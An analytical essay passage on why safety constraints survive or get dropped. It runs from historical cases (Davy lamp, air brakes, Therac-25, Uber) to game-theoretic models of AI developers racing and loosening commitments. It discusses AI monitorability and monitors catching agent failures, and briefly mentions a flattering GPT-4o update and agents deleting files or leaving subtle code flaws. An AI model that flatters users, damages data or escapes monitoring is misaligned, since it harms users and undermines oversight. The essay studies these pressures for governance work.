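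Davy refused to patent the lamp and said he only wanted to serve humanity. Ruston, in *Humphry Davy in 1816*, thinks the economic case probably persuaded the mine owners more than the humanitarian one. A June 1816 letter to Davy supports this. In it, the colliery engineer John Buddle praised the lamp, after three months of daily use, as an invention that would "prolong our supply of mineral coal". Performance was therefore probably a main reason the owners adopted the lamp, though not why Davy invented it.

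Historians give different accounts of how the lamp affected the number of deaths. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, Buddle told the House of Lords in 1829 that the lamp had reduced explosions, but that average loss of life over 34 years, scarcely half of them with the lamp, had stayed about the same. He attributed this to owners working dangerous mines that would have been impossible to work without it. Edwards, in *The Miners' Safety Lamp*, writes that explosions increased. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east had risen steeply before 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards.

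These accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem because they use different measures. If a coalfield's output doubles from 2 million to 4 million tons a year while annual deaths stay at 50, deaths per million tons fall from 25 to 12.5. Neither the number of deaths nor the rate per ton gives the risk to an individual miner, which also depends on how many people worked underground and for how long.

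Buddle's explanation was also convenient for him, since he managed collieries and had championed the lamp. The lamp itself may have been partly to blame. Davy knew that a draught of 6 or 7 feet per second could blow the flame against the gauze and heat it enough to cause an explosion. In 1843, The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* summarised a three-year local investigation, which concluded that mine owners had relied far too much on lamps and neglected ventilation.

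When ventilation did improve, it made the old lamps more dangerous. A Royal Commission that sat from 1879 to 1886 tested over 250 lamps and, according to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*, warned that many mines still used the older types, although air now moved fast enough underground to drive the flame out of an unshielded lamp. The constraint had weakened even though nobody had changed the lamp or the rules for using it.

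A lamp that made work harder fared much worse. In 1835, a parliamentary committee strongly recommended a lamp by Upton and Roberts. Five years later, the South Shields investigators found that not one northern mine had adopted it. The lamp was safer than Davy's when handled carefully, but a breath or a sudden movement could put it out. The investigators thought that miners would do dangerous things to keep it lit, so the owners' refusal wasn't simply a choice of output over safety.

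Electric lamps eventually ended the Davy lamp's advantage as a source of light, but mines kept flame lamps to detect gas, because the flame changes when methane is present. According to a 2005 article quoted by Edwards, every pit deputy, the official responsible for safety in part of a mine, still had to carry one. This is a fairly clear case of a constraint being repurposed after its original benefit ended, although the use wasn't new, since Davy had pointed out in 1815 that his lamp could warn of gas. Because deputies were required to carry the lamps, we can't tell from this case whether owners would have kept them voluntarily.

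### Air brakes

In the nineteenth century, brakemen on American freight trains rode on the cars to work the brakes by hand. Many fell off or hit overhead obstructions. In about 1887, George Westinghouse adapted his passenger-train air brake for long freight trains, which let the driver brake the whole train from the locomotive. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, writes that railroads began to install it after 1888 because it improved both safety and productivity. In 1893, Congress required power brakes in the Safety Appliance Act, along with automatic couplers, which spared workers from going between the cars.

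A better brake lets a railroad choose between stopping sooner and running faster. For steady braking,

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

If a new brake doubles the deceleration, a train travelling at 30 mph stops in half the distance. It could instead travel at 42 mph and stop in the same distance as before. Air brakes on every car also help with heavier trains, because each added car brings its own braking force.

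Air brakes made heavier and faster trains more practical, but the trend began before most freight trains had them. The Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993) describes bridges collapsing under ever heavier and faster trains in the decades after the Civil War.

The table gives Aldrich's figures for annual deaths per thousand American trainmen, the workers who ran the trains. The third row is the total minus the first two rows.

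| Cause of death | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Falls from cars and overhead obstructions | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Everything else | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Deaths from the two dangers the law addressed fell by 23%, while deaths from everything else rose by 62%. Railroads may have used some of the extra braking power to run trains more dangerously. But the economy was also recovering from a depression, and busier railroads tend to have more accidents. The figures don't separate these explanations.

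Railroads adopted the air brake partly because it raised productivity, but it never stopped being useful, so it meets only the first part of the test. A railroad that removed it would have broken the law and had to rehire brakemen.

### Do people use up the safety they gain?

People who feel better protected may take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea well known in 1975, when he argued that drivers would respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. A book chapter on driver behaviour, Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), expresses the size of the response in a formula:

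actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes behaviour

If f is 0, people behave as before. If f is −1, they cancel the whole gain, and below −1 they end up less safe than they started.

In one experiment, drivers crossed in front of an oncoming car, and researchers could restrict how quickly the drivers' own car accelerated. Without the restriction, the extra power should have given drivers another 0.50 seconds of safety, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. This gives f = −0.37/0.50 = −0.74, so they kept about a quarter of the gain. For laws requiring seat belts, the chapter puts f between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers gave up little if any of the protection. At the other extreme, one large study found that pedestrians were about twice as likely to be hit on painted crossings as on unpainted ones, after adjusting for how many people used each.

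The best-known test of risk compensation involved taxi drivers in Munich and anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a summary of the study, describes it as a test of a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour until their risk returns to the level they accept, so f is −1 in the long run. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS, recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

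Taxis with and without ABS had about the same number of crashes. Those with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and their drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice than they should have, even with better brakes. The study identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. But the extra crashes were less severe than the ones ABS prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm overall.

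Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own cars. Still, the types of crashes can change without a change in driving. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans compared seven General Motors models from the last year without ABS and the first year with it. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, even if its own driver behaves as before.

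Later American research found little sign of riskier driving on ordinary roads. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (2002), Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues lent cars to 12 people for two months and disabled the ABS for one of those months. They told the drivers that the study was about testing equipment. ABS made no significant difference to speed, acceleration or following distance. With only 12 drivers, the study could have missed a modest effect, but an earlier study of passing cars in Ohio also found no significant difference in speed.

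Mazzae and colleagues also review a test-track study in which drivers with ABS did go faster, after someone had explained its benefits and let them practise. In a telephone survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had ABS, so they could hardly take advantage of it. Taxi drivers may also gain more from driving fast than most people do, so risk compensation probably depends on both awareness and reward. The chapter's author prefers the term "human behavior feedback", because "risk compensation" assumes an explanation that the evidence may not support.

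Carmakers introduced ABS as a safety measure, so it fails the first part of the test. But it shows how a constraint can stay in place while the people it protects offset some of its benefit.

### Three checks that engineers left out

Engineers have also left out safety checks to save resources. Investigators have studied the three best-known cases in detail, but none involves a constraint adopted mainly to improve performance.

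The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous without the target in place. Earlier models had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop the beam from firing in that state, whereas the Therac-25 relied mostly on software. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died.

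In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported on their investigation of the Therac-25 accidents. They found that the manufacturer had chosen not to duplicate all the older hardware protections, and noted that manufacturers were increasingly deciding such backups weren't worth the expense. One of the software errors also existed in the older Therac-20. When students at a teaching hospital triggered it on that machine, a fuse blew and nobody was hurt. The hardware had masked the error, which made the software look more reliable than it was. After the accidents, the company added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

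The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996, after its guidance software tried to convert a number into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had identified seven conversions that might fail in this way. They protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity.

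The engineers had reasons to think the three were safe, and they were right for Ariane 4, the rocket they wrote the software for. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way. The calculation that failed served no purpose after Ariane 5 had lifted off. It had been useful for restarting a late countdown on Ariane 4, and the developers left it in partly because they didn't want to change software that worked.

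In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to make erratic behaviour less likely. Unnecessary hard braking is unpleasant for passengers and can cause crashes. Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but the system wasn't designed to alert her when emergency braking was necessary.

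The NTSB's final report adds that Uber's software waited one second after detecting an imminent collision, in case the detection was a false alarm. At 40 mph, a car travels nearly 60 feet in that time. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. The operator was looking at her phone. Her inattention was much like that of users who approve an AI agent's actions without reading them. Uber later removed the delay, left Volvo's braking on and put a second operator back in its cars.

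After people died in the Therac-25 and Uber cases, both companies restored protection they had removed. This is evidence that a serious accident can reverse such a decision, although by then they also faced regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity.

### What accident reports leave out

These investigations are good evidence of how a missing check can lead to disaster, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does, because nobody sets up an inquiry when a company removes a check and nothing happens.

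Suppose 1,000 companies each remove a safety check, and 10 of them have a serious accident as a result. In the 10 accident reports, removing the check ended badly every time, although it did so for only 1% of the companies. The reports also omit companies that kept a costly check for decades. A collection of famous accidents may therefore make removal look more common and more dangerous than it is.

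Ariane shows how easily a history can leave out cases in which nothing went wrong. The same unprotected conversions had flown on Ariane 4 without causing a failure. If the European space programme had never built a faster rocket, few people outside it would have heard of the conversions, and the decision to save computing time would have looked sensible.

### A check that came back

Programs store lists of data in arrays. If an array has 10 items and the program tries to access the twelfth, a bounds check stops it. Without the check, the program may read or overwrite whatever is next in memory, which can corrupt data or let an attacker take control. Each check takes a little time, and a program may run billions of them.

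Bounds checks come closer to passing the test than the three missing safeguards do. While programmers are writing a program, the checks save them work by showing where errors are. Once the program seems to work, the checks help less but still slow it down. Many programmers therefore used them during testing and switched them off before release. In 1973, the computer scientist Tony Hoare compared this to wearing a life jacket while training on dry land and taking it off at sea.

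Hoare returned to the subject in his 1980 Turing Award lecture. His team had written a compiler that added bounds checks to the programs it translated into machine instructions. When the team later asked customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off, all of them said no, because they knew how often out-of-bounds accesses occurred in real use. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still hadn't learned this lesson. Much of the world's software never had these checks, because C and later C++ became dominant in systems programming, and neither checks ordinary array accesses by default.

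In November 2024, Google reported that it had added bounds checks to the standard C++ library used across hundreds of millions of lines of its code. The checks slowed its services by an average of only 0.30%. Google found more than 1,000 bugs through the work and expected the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Its programs crashed from invalid memory access about 30% less often.

The overhead of checks had fallen mainly because compilers had improved. If a loop goes through an array from the first item to the last, a modern compiler can often prove that every access is valid and leave out the checks. It can also use records of how a program normally runs to arrange the instructions so that a successful check takes very little time. For a company with 100,000 servers, an overhead of 0.3% is equivalent to about 300 machines, compared with 10,000 for an overhead of 10%.

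Google's figures avoid much of the bias in accident reports, because they cover its services in general and not only the ones that failed. However, they don't show a company making a large sacrifice for safety. The checks came to take little computing time after attacks on software had made memory errors more damaging, and they also saved engineers time by revealing bugs. The case suggests that a dropped constraint can return when it becomes less of a burden, even if the original benefit never fully comes back.

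### Rasmussen's model of drift

In a 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general explanation for why safety margins shrink. He described an organisation's way of working as a point that moves inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes out of business, beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can accept, and beyond the third, it has an accident.

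Managers push the operating point away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the operating point towards the accident boundary. People can usually see what they save by taking a shortcut, but they rarely see how much closer it brings them to an accident. Safety campaigns and rules push in the other direction. Rasmussen also wanted organisations to make the boundary visible, so that people would know when they were close to it.

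Systems with several layers of protection make the boundary especially hard to see. Suppose a plant has 100 dangerous faults a year and three independent checks, each of which misses 1 fault in 100:

| Checks in place | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 years |
| 2 | 100 years |
| 1 | 1 year |

A manager who removes the first check makes accidents 100 times as likely, but probably won't see one during their career. A successor who sees no accidents on record may conclude that the second check is unnecessary too. The Therac-25's designers had a similarly misleading safety record, because the older machines' hardware had kept software errors from hurting anyone.

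The model fits several of these cases. Mine owners avoided a safer lamp that slowed work, and Uber disabled braking that made its cars harder to test. Google returned to bounds checks once they slowed programs so little that there was less pressure to leave them out. Hoare's customers, however, kept their checks even though removing them would have made their programs faster. They had apparently seen enough errors to know what the checks prevented, which in Rasmussen's terms means they could see the boundary.

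But Rasmussen's model may fit any outcome. If an organisation drops a check, one can say that the pressure to cut costs was stronger, and if it keeps the check, that the pressure for safety was. Rasmussen also developed the model largely from studies of disasters, including the chemical leak at Bhopal and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, so it has the same bias as accident reports.

To test Rasmussen's model fairly, researchers would have to measure the pressures on companies before knowing the outcome. They could choose a group of companies that use the same costly check, record how much each would save by dropping it and how closely regulators watch, and follow them all for ten years. It would count against the model if companies with the most to gain and the least supervision kept the check as often as the others, or if companies regularly restored checks when costs hadn't fallen,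 nobody had been hurt and no regulator had asked them to.

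## What do developers' incentives predict?

Economic models of AI development quantify pressures like those Rasmussen described, so their predictions can be tested. The most hopeful prediction is that safety methods that improve performance will spread without help from regulators.

### The optimistic argument

In a 2024 essay on negative alignment taxes, AE Studio argued that the financial incentives to build more capable AI are so strong that a plan that ignores them is unrealistic. Developers who adopt a costly safety method will tend to lose ground to rivals who skip it. But if a method makes models both safer and better, even a developer with no interest in safety has to adopt it to stay competitive, as AE Studio thinks happened with RLHF. The company's ideal is a method that removes the risk of catastrophe and improves performance so much that nobody could build a leading model without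 it.

In 2025 AE Studio put the argument to American policymakers and compared safe AI to solar power. Solar cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, so even people who don't care about the climate buy it. But the price fell after decades of research funding and policy support, so the comparison supports subsidising safety research, which AE Studio also wants, more than leaving it to the market.

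Critics of the 2024 essay pointed out that a developer compares a safety method with the best other use of the same money. If spending $10 million on the method raises a test score by 2 points, and spending it on more data raises the score by 5, a developer that chooses the method gives up 3 points. Another objection was that safety work could improve products on average while the safeguards that the most dangerous systems need remain expensive.

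A negative tax can also be temporary. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them usable. Later safety measures offered drivers less, and seat belts were very unpopular when governments first required them. AE Studio's argument explains why a developer indifferent to safety would adopt a constraint, but such a developer has no reason to keep it once the benefit is gone.

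### A keep-or-drop model

A developer that cares only about its own results will keep a constraint as long as

G + A > C

G is the constraint's payoff in performance or sales, A is the private loss it prevents, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and C is the cost of running it. All three are in millions of dollars a year.

With G = 5, A = 1 and C = 2, the constraint leaves the developer $4 million a year better off. If a new training method then gives the same performance without the constraint, G falls to 0. The constraint now brings in $1 million a year and costs $2 million, so the developer drops it. The formula doesn't include harm to other people. If the constraint also prevented $100 million of such harm a year, keeping it would leave everyone together $99 million a year better off, but the developer would still drop it.

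Some constraints can be loosened by degrees, like the KL penalty, which has an adjustable weight. A developer would weaken such a constraint until the drawbacks of loosening it further outweighed the benefits.

Removing a constraint also requires engineers to change the system and test it again. Suppose this has a one-time cost of $2 million and, with G at 0, removal saves $1 million a year. A developer that plans one year ahead would keep the constraint, because it would spend $2 million to save $1 million, but one that plans four years ahead would save $4 million and so would drop it.

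If restoring the constraint cost $4 million, the developer with the four-year plan would drop it when G fell below 0.5 but restore it only when G rose above 2. Between those values, the developer would change nothing. Two companies with identical incentives can therefore behave differently because of their histories, and a company may keep a constraint for years only because it already has it.

Inertia probably protects AI constraints less than practices in older industries. Developers can remove some constraints, like the KL penalty, just by changing a setting. They also train new models often, and each new model is an easy opportunity to leave a constraint out.

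The formula omits motives other than profit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that lost usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but may account for less than half of what determines feasibility. Employees may object to dropping a safeguard, or managers may care about the people it protects. The model is most useful for predicting what happens when nobody inside the company will defend the constraint.

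### Adding a rival

Competition can push a developer to drop a constraint that it would prefer everyone to keep. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models two developers that share a market in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. Suppose the market is worth 12, precautions cost 1, and skipping them doubles a developer's speed. Suppose also that each developer that skips them causes accidents that cost the two developers 2 each, perhaps because the public loses trust in AI. Each cell gives the first developer's earnings, then the rival's.

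| | Rival keeps the constraint | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First developer keeps it | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| First developer drops it | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both keep the constraint, each earns 12/2 − 1 = 5. A developer that drops it first takes two thirds of the market and earns 8 − 2 = 6, while its rival earns 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The rival can raise its earnings from 1 to 2 by dropping the constraint too, which leaves each developer with 2 instead of 5.

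Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition for when it is rational to keep such a constraint. If p is the chance that the rival keeps it, then with the numbers above the condition is

5p + 1(1 − p) > 6p + 2(1 − p)

The left side is always 1 less than the right, so no amount of trust makes keeping the constraint rational. If customers punish a company that drops the constraint first, so that it earns 4 instead of 6, keeping the constraint is rational when p is above one half. Trust now helps because betraying a cooperative rival earns less than cooperating with it. Askell and colleagues add that companies are also more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual restraint, lose less if a rival betrays them, and would lose more in a race where nobody shows restraint.

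They also note that cooperation is easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each developer keeps the constraint until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. Dropping it first gains 1 in the current round but loses 3 in every later one, so keeping it is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least 25%. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, the chance has to be at least 50%. This delay matters in AI because outsiders can't see most training decisions. The use of recurrent depth in Astra, for example, became public through a news report.

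People in an experiment also reacted strongly to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

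Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. In the fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. If companies behave similarly, they may respond more to a rival dropping a constraint than to new evidence of danger. But the researchers hadn't planned the analyses that produced these results, and the game was short and put only the players themselves at risk.

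### What race models find and assume

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much competing teams would cut safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams.

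Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival that would have succeeded is worth e, so the cut gains the team about ε × s × e/μ. It also costs ε/n, because the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway and would now be more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the cost are equal when

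s = μ/(e × n)

or s = 1 if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Knowledge makes matters worse. With two teams and e = 1, the risk is 67% if they know their own capabilities or everyone's, because a weak team learns that it needs to take risks and a strong team learns when a rival is close.

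In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that causes a disaster loses everything, yet teams still cut safety. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down and that there is a single winner. Their model therefore can't represent a constraint that improves performance, and can describe only what might happen after the constraint stops doing so.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) allow for safety either helping sales or conflicting with performance. Their parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. It can be negative if only safe systems sell, and they give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computation used for them, and a developer quadruples both amounts.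 If θ is −0.5, so that safety helps sales, the developer's odds of avoiding a disaster become 2.8 times as high. If θ is 1.5, so that safety and performance conflict strongly, the odds fall by 29%.

Even a breakthrough that makes safety cheaper may not reduce risk, because AI companies can use it to build riskier, more capable systems, just as railroads could use better brakes to run faster trains. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model that Trager and four colleagues used to study this.

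For example, a company that accepts a 10% risk of disaster might be limited to a performance of 50. A new method lets it reach 80 at the same risk. If it goes to 80 to stay ahead of its rivals, it is no safer than before. But if technical limits stop it at 60, and risk is proportional to performance, its risk falls to 7.5%. Small safety improvements may therefore help most at reckless companies, which are already pushing performance as far as they can. The model leaves out the possibility that the new method encourages researchers to raise those limits.

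More recently, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models whether two competing companies would slow down if a disaster would end both their profits. The danger begins when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, and grows as the gap widens. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up, even without a regulator. In between, either behaviour can be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities, because a company can build up a lead before its rival responds.

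Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about voluntary restraint. In the paper's main scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule for all three on how much computation goes to research would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Each company races partly because it counts only its own share of the added danger, but mostly because it wants to win. If one company slows down on its own, its rivals only partly match it.

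These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then set the companies' desire to win at the level that would make them race that fast. The model can show how such a race might work, but it can't confirm that companies are in one.

Applying these models to a particular constraint also requires checking that dropping it would make a developer faster. Some of the reasoning-model projects dropped the KL penalty and saw no clear gain. Askell and colleagues point out that being first may not be worth much either, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

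### Does trust become more valuable as agents improve?

The benefit of a constraint could also grow. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment risks at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that monitorability and control would probably soon become a major bottleneck for responsible AI development. He reasoned that the risk from any remaining misalignment grows with a model's capabilities. Others go further and argue that alignment is itself a capability, because people can't make much use of a powerful system they don't trust.

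Suppose an agent saves a company $20 each time it answers a customer's email, and a bad mistake costs $200. The agent is worth using if it makes such a mistake less than 10% of the time. Running the payroll might save $2,000 each time, but a serious failure could cost $2 million, so the failure rate has to stay below 0.1%. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time is worth using for email but not for payroll. If a monitor catches 90% of its failures, the rate falls to 0.05%, and the company can let it run the payroll too. The monitor is therefore worth more for the more demanding job.

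This argument is strongest when the customer suffers the failure and can see what caused it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, could lose its reputation if its chatbot gave customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such businesses spend money on safety themselves and will also pay more for a safer model.

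The provider may still invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. For example, a safety improvement might cost the provider $6 million and be worth $4 million to each of three customers, or $12 million in total. If the provider can recover only a third of that total in higher fees, it loses $2 million by making the improvement. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the model, so these results apply mainly to ordinary errors such as bad advice or toxic language.

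Trust protects a constraint much less when failures are hidden, delayed or borne by others. In the keep-or-drop model, the private loss A can be broken down into

A = expected harm × share noticed × share that arrives soon enough to matter × share the developer pays for

Suppose a constraint doesn't improve performance, costs 2 a year and prevents 10 a year in expected harm. The shares in this table are invented to illustrate how quickly the incentive can disappear.

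| Kind of failure | Noticed | Soon enough | Paid by developer | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | 90% | 100% | 50% | 4.5 | Kept |
| An agent leaves a subtle flaw in code | 10% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | Dropped |
| Damage appears years later | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.45 | Dropped |
| Strangers bear most of the harm | 90% | 100% | 5% | 0.45 | Dropped |

In 2019, Askell and colleagues gave reasons to expect all of these problems in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and even its developer may not know. Many harms fall on third parties, such as defendants whom a court assesses with a biased algorithm. A harm can also be too large for a company to pay for. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a company worth $10 billion that cares only about profit has no reason to worry about the other $90 billion.

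Some cases in AI practice fit this analysis. Users seemed to like the flattery in the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI got no warning from their reactions. The attack on Hugging Face was plain to everyone, and OpenAI extended its monitoring afterwards. Visible failures seem to make monitoring more valuable to a company, though one incident can't show how long the effect lasts.

Customers also want a system that works, and they may not care how the developer makes it work. A company could satisfy them with a sandbox or a refund policy while its model's reasoning became unreadable. The growing value of trust therefore gives more reason to expect some form of protection than to expect any particular constraint to survive.

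Carroll referred only to responsible developers. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI research. In a comment on the statement, Carroll worried that this kind of pressure between countries would leave less and less margin for error. People who expected the market to reward enough caution would have had little reason to sign.

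### What would change the outcome

In the first example, where G is 0, A is 1 and C is 2, the developer will keep the constraint only if extra benefits, penalties or savings total more than $1 million a year.

Liability works by raising A. If the constraint prevents $100 million a year in harm to others, making the developer pay for just over 1% of that harm is enough. This works only if courts can trace the harm to the developer and the developer has the money to pay. Liability is therefore likely to work better for deleted files than for a catastrophe.

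A legal mandate can work before anyone is hurt. If regulators have a 20% chance each year of catching a developer that has dropped the constraint, a fine of more than $5 million makes dropping it unprofitable. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure are the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from getting to market quickly. AI companies may be harder to regulate because they can relocate. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, but very strict ones can make the business unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market.

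Shared standards address the fear of losing to a rival. In the table with two developers, a penalty of 2 for dropping the constraint cuts the reward for dropping it first from 6 to 4, and the reward for following a rival from 2 to 0. Each developer then does better by keeping it, whatever the other does. This works only if dropping the constraint actually carries a penalty. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and expects it won't slow the race, although the audits could still lower risk.

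Customer demand gives developers a reason to keep a safety constraint. If buyers paid a developer an extra $1.1 million a year for a model with readable reasoning, the developer would keep the reasoning readable even if no law required it. Buyers would need a reliable way to tell which models have readable reasoning, such as published tests by an independent body.

The remaining option is to reduce the constraint's cost. If its running cost fell from 2 to 0.9, the developer would keep it for the private loss it prevents, even with no performance payoff. Google similarly returned to bounds checks in ordinary software once their overhead had fallen. Safety research can lower costs without the agreement of rivals or governments, which makes it the most practical part of AE Studio's proposal. But in Trager and colleagues' model, a developer may respond to lower safety costs by taking more risk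 elsewhere. Less costly constraints are therefore more likely to survive, but how much they reduce the total risk depends on how hard developers are competing.

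## Do constraints adopted for safety alone last longer?

The keep-or-drop model predicts the same outcome for two constraints with the same costs and benefits, even if a developer adopted one for performance and the other for safety.

A claim that performance-based constraints are fragile needs a comparison with constraints adopted for safety alone. Suppose 100 constraints adopted for performance no longer improve it, and developers drop 60 of them within five years. If developers also drop 60 of every 100 constraints adopted for safety alone, the reason for adoption explains none of the losses. If they drop only 20 of every 100, the reason may matter a great deal.

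Constraints adopted for safety alone could last longer than those adopted for performance, or not as long, and there are arguments for both. A company that accepts a burdensome constraint for safety has shown that it will make some sacrifice for safety, and it probably employs people who will defend the constraint. But that constraint is a burden from the first day, whereas one adopted for performance may have years to become part of a company's tools and habits before anyone has a reason to remove it.

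### Three promises that developers loosened

In 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms" (Data Center Dynamics). Google removed the list in February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The new text describes how Google will develop its products instead of ruling some out.

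Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). In a letter, Senator Markey's office called Google's replacement language vague.

OpenAI made a smaller change two months later. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. The first version, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more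 protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks. The clause lets one careless company loosen the rules at another. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under it, so the clause may not have loosened the company's requirements in practice.

Anthropic changed the most ambitious of the three promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

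The rewrite of 24 February 2026 split the policy into what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding measures are in the second group, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The version in force since July promises a delay in two situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
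- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

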